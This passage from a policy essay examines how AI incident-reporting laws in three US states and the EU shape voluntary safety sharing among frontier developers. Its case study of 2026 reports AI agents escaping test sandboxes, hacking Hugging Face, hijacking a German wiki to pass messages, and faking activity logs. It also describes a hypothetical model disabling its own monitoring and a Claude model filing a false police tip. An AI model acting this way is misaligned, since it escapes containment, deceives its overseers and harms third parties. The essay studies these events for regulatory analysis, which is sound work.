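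Sending the prompt to other FMF members creates no reportable event for the developer, but the warning could lead to a reporting duty for a recipient. If the recipient searches its records and finds that an attacker used the same prompt on its own model and that someone died as a result, it would have ten days to report the death under the Code. In New York and Illinois, if the harm was on a catastrophic scale, it would have 72 hours from learning enough to believe that an incident had occurred. A company worried about having to report might therefore be more reluctant to investigate a warning than to send one.

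An attorney general who obtained the message could use it to show that the developer knew about the weakness. The message would rarely prove a violation, because the state laws do not require models to resist every jailbreak. They require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The message would matter if, for example, the developer had promised in its framework to fix such flaws within a week and had not done so.

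The federal cybersecurity law of 2015 may offer some protection because it covers methods of defeating a security control, but it is unsettled whether a model's safeguards count as one.

### An attempted theft of model weights

No state law requires a company to report a break-in where intruders use an employee's stolen password to reach the servers that hold an unreleased model's weights, but security staff cut them off before they copy anything. Even a successful theft must be reported only if it leads to death or bodily injury, or to harm on a catastrophic scale. LawAI points out that California's law, SB 53, will therefore often not cover a foreign government's theft of a model. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a wider definition that includes thefts causing loss of property, but that definition does not apply to the company's own duty to report.

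The Code is stricter. According to METR's summary, it gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. Breaking into the servers might count as a serious breach even if the intruders took nothing, but an attack that failed at the login page would not be a breach. It is also unclear how far the Act covers a model that the company has not yet placed on the European market.

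Telling peers about the attempt would not create a duty to report it. The 2015 cybersecurity law was written to cover information such as the attackers' addresses and tools, so the company has some protection when sharing them, as long as Congress keeps the law in force. But that protection covers only the sharing, not the security failure behind the attack. California requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer secures unreleased weights. If the company told its peers that the intruders got in because it had skipped a check described in its framework, the message would be evidence of a violation.

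The company can avoid this by sending details about the attackers and leaving out its own mistake. The law would then probably make the warning less useful rather than prevent it, because the recipients would not learn which check to inspect in their own systems.

### A test that shows a dangerous biological capability

Suppose a developer tests a model before release and finds that it could give expert-level help in making a biological weapon. Nobody has been harmed, so this is not a critical safety incident in any of the three states. If a large developer releases the model, it must still publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, though it may redact details to protect public safety or trade secrets. If it uses the model only internally, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months.

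Other developers could therefore wait months for a finding they would want immediately, and might never see an internal summary. LawAI adds that the summaries cover only the assessments a developer chooses to make. A company can tell the state less by assessing its models less thoroughly, as Arnold and Llerena also warned.

Before putting a model on the market in Europe, a company that has signed the Code must send the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. LawAI argues that a material increase in biological risk could already count as a serious incident if regulators read the Act in light of its purpose, though a developer's lawyers could reasonably disagree.

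Telling FMF members would not trigger any of these duties, but of the three examples, this message is the most likely to reveal a violation. A company's framework must explain how it identifies dangerous capabilities and what it does about them. If the company told its rivals that a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds, and it had not applied the safeguards it promised, the message would be a record of the breach.

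The state laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company privately warned its rivals in alarming terms but reassured the public, the warning would help show that the public statement was misleading.

Honest companies have less to fear, because both violations require the company to have broken a promise or misled someone, and the ban on misleading statements exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. But early test results are often wrong, and a lawyer may worry that a first message expressing alarm will look damaging beside a less worrying published conclusion, even if further testing justified the change. The lawyer may therefore advise the company to wait until the results are final before sharing them.

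The 2015 cybersecurity law is unlikely to protect information about capabilities of concern, because a description of what a model can do is neither a sign of an attack nor a defence against one. This makes the category the least protected of the three in the FMF's agreement. But the laws can't fully explain why the FMF has published no clear example of an exchange in this category, because much of the sharing the FMF has described happened before California's law applied.

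### Are the reporting triggers too broad?

The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies should share near misses and other worrying signs through voluntary channels, and that "overly broad mandatory reporting triggers" could discourage them from doing so. The triggers in current state laws are narrow. Wei and Heim count events that could have caused harm as incidents, but the state definitions leave out almost all such events. A company can therefore tell its peers about most jailbreaks, failed attacks and test results without describing a reportable incident.

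The state fines are also small. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. If a company thinks a message adds a 5% chance of that fine, the expected penalty (qP in the notation used earlier) is $50,000. The European figure could be much higher. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, so a 5% chance of it gives an expected penalty of €30 million. Real fines would usually be well below the maximum, but a company that fears regulatory penalties should worry far more about EU regulators than about California's.

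A company may worry even more about private lawsuits. The state laws leave existing legal claims in place, so someone harmed by a model could use the company's messages to its rivals as evidence of negligence. That risk existed before the mandates, so they are not the cause of any reduction in sharing that results from it.

The FMF's argument is strongest for models that deceive their developers. Suppose staff find a model switching off part of its monitoring during ordinary internal work. The law requires a report only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and reasonable experts could disagree about whether it does. If a researcher writes to a rival's safety team that the behaviour is a serious warning sign, the message is evidence that the company believed the risk had grown. In New York and Illinois, it could also help show when the 72 hours began. The company's lawyers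 therefore have a reason to delay the message until they have decided whether to report, but other developers would benefit most from checking their own models during that delay.

California may soon widen its definition of a reportable incident. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face, Executive Order N-9-26 directed state agencies to recommend changes, including covering incidents in which developers lose control of a model. LawAI proposes that developers report any unauthorised access to unreleased weights, any case in which a model gets around its controls, and any cyberattack that a model carries out on its own, whether or not harm results. These events are observable, so a company would have less reason to fear that a candid message would cause an unclear incident to be decided against it.

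LawAI also proposes a duty to report near misses and any other incident that a developer considers important to public safety, public health or national security. It argues that relying on the developer's own opinion avoids legal uncertainty. But a warning to rivals would be some of the best evidence that the developer considered an incident important. A developer that warned its rivals about a worrying result without telling the state would have to explain why it thought the result mattered to them but not to the public. The FMF fears a similar situation. Legislators could keep the wider duty and reduce this problem by barring the use of messages between rivals to prove what a developer believed.

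The FMF also complains that short deadlines can force companies to report before they understand what happened. The state laws largely avoid this by requiring little detail. In Illinois, for example, a developer has 72 hours to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain description. LawAI regards the lack of detail in California's reports as a defect, because the state cannot require a follow-up. The Code answers both objections by staging its reports, with updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report, including root causes, within 60 days of its resolution.

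From January 2027, a single serious event could require notices to five authorities, one each in California, New York and the EU and two in Illinois. The states may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, but their laws don't say the same for reports filed in another state. Such events are rare, so the notices are unlikely to take much time away from voluntary sharing. The quarterly summaries are a more regular burden, since a developer might have to file up to 12 a year across the three states.

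### What mandates can do that peer exchange cannot

A mandate covers companies that decline to cooperate, while voluntary exchange between companies cannot require anything of outsiders, however dangerous their models are. For example, Elon Musk's xAI is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), but METR lists it among the developers that the state and European laws cover.

Mandates also give governments information that companies might otherwise share only with each other. The FMF is still exploring how to share information with governments, whereas California's SB 53 already requires quarterly summaries of risks from companies' internal use of their models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment led by Scott Singer, presents gathering such information as the main purpose of SB 53, because policymakers may entrench bad rules if they act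 too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. The evidence is meant to help them make better decisions later.

Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since taken jobs that give them a stake in the subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote it, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen, another co-writer, works at the California office that receives the incident reports. They did the work before they moved, and their new employers do not all have the same interests, but readers should not treat them as complete outsiders.

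The argument also depends on how much the state learns. Ziosi and colleagues say that California still needs to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. A short description of a very rare disaster will not let officials check many of a company's claims. California may share incident reports with the governor, legislators, federal agencies and other state agencies, but LawAI notes that the law does not let it share them with developers that have the same weakness. Other developers and the public will get only an anonymised annual summary, the first due in 2027. Even legislators may receive redacted reports, according to CalMatters (2025). For now, mandatory reporting adds to the information that developers share with each other but cannot replace it.

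The third advantage is that laws can make promises enforceable. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, describes the law as putting companies' voluntary commitments into law to create a level playing field. A large developer that breaks its own published framework can now be fined. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The institute is a think tank that generally favours free markets, so support for this approach extends beyond people who usually favour regulation.

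Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to share every serious jailbreak with its peers within a week risks a fine if it misses the deadline, while one that says it will "consider" sharing does not. The Indian companies that cut their giving to the legal minimum suggest that this risk is real. SB 53 partly guards against it. A developer can still weaken its promises, but if it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

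The frameworks could also strengthen cooperation. Each one must explain how the developer uses "industry-consensus best practices", which gives companies a reason to help the FMF develop such practices. The RAISE Act also allows New York's regulators to consider extra reporting requirements that include "sharing plans and protocols". The wording is unclear, but it might let them ask developers how they intend to warn one another. If regulators required a plan but left the content of each warning voluntary, they could make free riding easier to notice without requiring developers to report every exchange.

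### Which protections the laws include

The AI laws contain some of the protections that help sharing bodies in cybersecurity and aviation, but they mostly protect reports to the government.

| Protection in other industries | State AI laws | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
| The public cannot obtain reports | Yes, for incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Confidentiality rules apply |
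| Nobody can sue a company for sharing information | No | No |
| Rivals have an antitrust exemption for sharing | No | No |
| Regulators may not use voluntary reports to punish lawful conduct | No | No |
| Those who report minor mistakes avoid punishment | No | No, but a report is not an admission of wrongdoing |
| A body without enforcement powers receives the reports | Partly in California and New York; no in Illinois | No |
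| Peers receive anonymised lessons quickly | No, only annual summaries | No duty to send them to peers |

In California, as in American aviation, one body receives reports and another handles enforcement. The state's emergency office receives the reports, and only the Attorney General can seek fines. But the office may pass the reports on, and nothing bars the Attorney General from using them. New York's office must consider sending reports to the Attorney General. In Illinois, developers send reports directly to the Attorney General, who also decides whether to sue.

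In Europe, the AI Office receives the incident reports and is part of the Commission, which enforces the law. Under the Commission's reporting template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This protects companies less than aviation's rules do, since the Commission could still fine a company for what its report describes. LawAI suggests that regulators either shield companies that report from sanctions, as in aviation, or announce that they will treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith.

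Such a promise would encourage companies to report to the Commission but would not by itself protect the messages they send to rivals. To protect those messages, legislators would need a separate rule that limited their use in enforcement but still let authorities punish the same conduct if they discovered it independently. The 2015 cybersecurity law and the aviation schemes both make a similar distinction.

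Laws in California and Illinois do protect individuals, which matters because disputes over discipline interrupted some airlines' reporting schemes. Developers may not punish safety staff for reporting what they reasonably believe is a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or a suitable person inside the company. Neither state includes staff at rival companies among the permitted recipients, so these laws would not protect a researcher who warned a friend at another developer without permission, even if the warning was accurate and useful.

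## The AI agent breaches of 2026 as a test case

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into other organisations' systems during tests by OpenAI and Anthropic. California's reporting law was in force, but state officials concluded that it did not cover the OpenAI case. The companies' choices about what to disclose are therefore some of the best available evidence of how open AI companies are when a reporting law is in force. Most of this evidence concerns what they told victims, regulators and the public, with little on what they told each other.

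### Who told whom

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards switched off. The models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. The main intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous agent had carried out the intrusion and that the company did not know which model the agent ran on. Hugging Face had also told law enforcement.

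According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's security staff to suspicious activity on their own network. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face, which had been investigating the same incident, had already replaced two of those credentials and come across the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

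| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed | To whom | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | OpenAI | JFrog, a software supplier | A flaw in JFrog's software that OpenAI's agents had exploited |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | The public | An intrusion by an unidentified AI agent |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face, then the public | Its own models were responsible |
| 27–30 July | Anthropic | Its testing partner and the victims, then the public | Its models had entered three organisations' systems |
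| 26 August | OpenAI | The public | A technical report on the Hugging Face breach |
| 5 September | OpenAI | The public | Its agents had taken over a German website in the spring |
| 9 October | Anthropic | The public | Its models had taken further unintended actions on real websites |

OpenAI had seen warning signs before the breach. In late May, one of its teams noticed that agents were passing messages to one another and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, security staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI reported the software flaw to its maker, JFrog, the next day and restarted its hacking tests the day after that. But there is no sign that it warned anyone outside the company about how its agents had behaved.

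This may have had little to do with secrecy. The managers who handled the July response did not know about the agents' message board or understand its importance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI also estimates that monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. A company cannot warn others about a danger its managers have not recognised, regardless of the law on concealment. One remedy is to penalise companies for failing to notice a breach, as in Laube and Böhme's model.

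### How one disclosure led to another

OpenAI's announcement almost certainly prompted Anthropic's review. Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it began the review in response to the OpenAI incident. The review started on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, a Claude model had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open.

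The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July did not identify the attacker, and Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI had done so. The crucial new fact was that a developer's own model had escaped during a test, because every other developer then knew to check its own tests.

Few exchanges between AI developers have had such a clear result. OpenAI disclosed an embarrassing fact within a day of making the connection, in enough detail for its rival Anthropic to act. Anthropic then found a problem of its own and began to fix it. It notified the three organisations on 27 July, though it could reach only two at first, and neither had noticed anything.

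But the warning came in a public post, and Anthropic mentions no private message from OpenAI, through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) or otherwise. The episode therefore shows that disclosure can help a competitor, but not that the FMF's confidential channel works. A public post also reaches developers outside the FMF, and Anthropic encouraged other companies to carry out similar reviews. By September, Meta had also disclosed a similar incident, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

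Anthropic had a competitive reason to follow OpenAI's example. Its post lists ways in which its incidents compared well with OpenAI's: it had found them by searching its records, its models had not needed a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, and its newest model had stopped after identifying its target as real. A company that discloses second can present itself as the more careful of the two, which lowers c, the competitive disadvantage of sharing, and may even turn it into an advantage.

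The exchange with Hugging Face also helped both sides. Hugging Face had found that the safeguards on commercial AI models blocked its attempts to analyse the attack, because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It used an open-weight model instead and reported the problem to the companies concerned. OpenAI then gave Hugging Face access to a programme for trusted security teams.

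### Why California's law did not require a report

Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told California legislators at a hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Most of the law's definitions of a reportable incident require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the hack caused none of these.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives as a further reason that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. This is less certain, because the exclusion applies to models that deceive their developers during a test designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity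 logs. A regulator could argue that this was deception meant to evade monitoring, but would still have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

Snow spoke 16 days before the investigators published that finding. There is no sign that the state changed its position afterwards. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company.

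OpenAI therefore disclosed more to the public than California required it to report confidentially to the state. Even if the breach had been reportable, SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to announce it publicly.

European law is harder to rule out as an influence. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents begins once a model is on the market, and OpenAI has attributed most of the Hugging Face attack to a research model it never released. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part and copied some private data from Hugging Face. A cautious lawyer could have advised OpenAI to notify the EU in case the duty applied.

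OpenAI and Anthropic both informed the European Commission before their incidents became public, a Commission official said on 31 July (*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*). JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) also reports that they informed EU officials. These briefings may have been voluntary, precautionary or legally required, so they are poor evidence of what the companies would have done without a mandate.

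The breach also changed OpenAI's position on state regulation. In 2024 its leaders opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill that California's governor vetoed. After the breach they called for strengthening SB 53. Goryachev, who writes about AI on a personal website, reports that OpenAI cited its own July incident as the reason and argued that states have to regulate AI safety while there is no federal statute.

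OpenAI asked for a stronger law, which suggests it did not think a reporting duty would make candour too dangerous. A common duty could also help a company that has already come forward, because it would require silent rivals to do the same. But OpenAI had little to lose by asking, since it had already disclosed the breach and California's attorney general was investigating it. Supporting a new law also gave it a chance to influence the wording.

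### Other pressures to disclose

OpenAI could not have expected to keep the Hugging Face breach secret for long. The victim had gone public, told law enforcement and held a clue that pointed to OpenAI. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, confessing added little to the penalty OpenAI already expected, because investigators would probably have identified it anyway. OpenAI's quick announcement is therefore weak evidence that it would volunteer something nobody else knew.

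OpenAI's reputation was also at stake. Fortune (2026) reported that by 24 July, executives at other AI companies were demanding more details and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about the incident. On 24 July, OpenAI promised a full technical report. Hugging Face, the victim, published a 23-page account of the attack a few days later, so a vague report from OpenAI would have compared badly.

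OpenAI also faced laws unrelated to AI safety reporting. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately carried out the same intrusion, it would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack, which makes a prosecution less likely, but the company's lawyers had to consider how prosecutors and Hugging Face would respond. OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) lists a Hugging Face lawsuit among events involving OpenAI's agents. Prompt disclosure can help a defendant appear responsible in court, but it also gives the other side evidence.

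OpenAI behaved differently when no victim had gone public. In the spring of 2026, its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, 4 September) reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day and promised to publish rules for disclosing such events.

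OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, nine days before the Reuters story, so it probably knew about the wiki at the time. The two cases involve the same company and similar behaviour by its agents, and California's law covered neither. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach within a day or so but said nothing about the wiki for weeks. The most obvious explanation for the difference is that Hugging Face had already reported its breach.

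Other explanations are possible. The wiki incident was much less serious, and nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm. OpenAI also learned of it while already under pressure over Hugging Face, and its lawyers may have feared giving investigators a second case. If so, scrutiny of the first incident suppressed disclosure of the second, which is close to what the FMF warns about. The published facts do not show which explanation is right.

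Anthropic's July disclosure is the better evidence of candour. The two victims it could reach had not noticed the breaches, and no journalist is known to have been pursuing the story. But Anthropic had reason to think someone might find out, because OpenAI's announcement had drawn attention to this kind of failure. Anthropic also published three days before the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Fear of fines could have encouraged it to disclose, in which case the regulation increased openness.

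Anthropic's later record is mixed. On 9 October 2026, it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In one July case, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to the October 2026 Fortune article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". That delay includes both the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it then took to tell the police, and only the second part could reflect legal caution.

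### What happened to the companies that disclosed

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack, and members of Congress demanded records from the company. OpenAI meanwhile let METR and Redwood Research examine how its models behaved. But it limited their review to 18 days of the models' activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had seen irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had handled the incident.

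OpenAI's own report follows a similar pattern. It describes in detail what the agents did, but says that the company is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Developers can therefore learn a lot about the models' behaviour but less about why people at OpenAI did not act on the early signs, which other companies might find just as useful. Lawyers worried about liability would recommend keeping the two subjects apart, but so would managers who only wanted to avoid embarrassment.

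In Europe, politicians disagreed about whether the companies had been open enough. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, told The Next Web, "We learned of it from a corporate blog." The Commission had been told earlier, so Benifei's complaint may show only that the information did not reach the Parliament.

The Commission then moved from voluntary documents to formal requests. Both companies had handed over material about their incidents, but the AI Office judged it insufficient, Euronews reported in October (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Commission's requests to leading developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

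The Commission can fine developers that supply incomplete information, so a company has more reason to be candid once it has received a formal request. But it may have less reason to volunteer information beforehand if it thinks that doing so will lead to a request. A mandate can therefore improve the answers regulators get while reducing the number of incidents that companies report unprompted.

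Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that by December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both sets of incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Act covers internal tests, a message to a rival about a model's behaviour in a test is more likely to become evidence in a Commission investigation, which gives companies more reason to avoid discussing such tests with each other.

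In November, Australia set out a plan for binding rules after an OpenAI agent entered a government portal. California was already considering a wider definition of a reportable incident. The breaches therefore increased the threat of regulation, which gives companies a reason to cooperate but also a reason to fear what they disclose.

### Did investigation discourage disclosure?

The events offer some support for the view that mandates and voluntary disclosure can coexist. OpenAI published its technical report more than three weeks after the Commission gained the power to fine it. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) described the Commission's first requests to developers, whose names the Commission withheld, and Anthropic published its October report a month later. If binding rules quickly stopped companies from disclosing voluntarily, neither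 report should have appeared. Anthropic's report is the stronger evidence, because OpenAI had promised its own in July and would have been criticised for withholding it.

The opposing view is that companies have now seen disclosure lead to investigation and will be more cautious about disclosing next time. This argument applies more to Anthropic than to OpenAI. Hugging Face's announcement would probably have led investigators to OpenAI anyway, but the Commission might never have learned of Anthropic's three incidents if Anthropic had said nothing. A developer that found similar incidents in its own records and kept silent would have avoided that scrutiny. Arnold and Llerena describe this penalty for candour.

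The Commission is investigating but has not yet imposed a penalty. If it takes no action, or reduces a fine because a company came forward, lawyers may conclude that disclosure is safer than they feared. If it imposes a large fine based mainly on what a company volunteered, they will conclude the opposite. Companies' behaviour after the decision will therefore be better evidence than their behaviour while they wait for it.

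One useful measure would be how quickly companies disclose incidents that their victims have not noticed. After finding its July incidents, Anthropic took three days to notify the victims and six days to publish. If companies later took several weeks to disclose such incidents but still responded quickly to those that victims had reported, fear of investigation would be a likely cause of the delay. A heavier workload or a rise in the number of incidents should slow the response to both kinds.

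Researchers could also check how often companies had already disclosed the incidents that outsiders discover. Suppose journalists, researchers and victims independently discover ten incidents in a year, six of which the companies had already disclosed. If outsiders discover another ten the next year and the companies had disclosed only two, the companies have probably become less candid. Researchers would not need to know the total number of incidents, but the incidents that outsiders discover would have to be similar in both years.

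Companies might also stop looking for breaches. Anthropic was able to search 141,006 test runs because it generally keeps records of them. A company that feared what such a search would reveal could keep fewer records or leave them unexamined, which would look to outsiders like an improvement in safety. Regulators could detect this by asking what records companies keep and how often they review them. Restrictive terms for outside investigators would be another sign, particularly if they covered even fewer days or topics than OpenAI's did.

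The companies that the Commission is not investigating may provide the best evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic could disclose less simply because lawyers tell clients to say little during an open case. If Google or xAI also became slower to disclose incidents after the Commission acted, this would suggest that they had learned from how it treated their rivals.

The breaches of 2026 cannot settle the question because they provide little more than one observation. OpenAI's disclosure led to Anthropic's, so the two are not independent. Within about two months, the Commission gained its power to fine, California's attorney general began investigating, more than 1,000 AI company employees called for a slowdown, and subscribers sued the largest developers under antitrust law. Any of these could have affected what companies were willing to say.

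Incidents that remain hidden are an even bigger problem. In July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that a model had escaped from a test, and that the others' silence did not prove they had nothing to report. Researchers can study only the incidents that companies announced or outsiders exposed. To measure how far fear of a mandate reduces disclosure, they would also need to count the incidents that companies discovered and successfully concealed.
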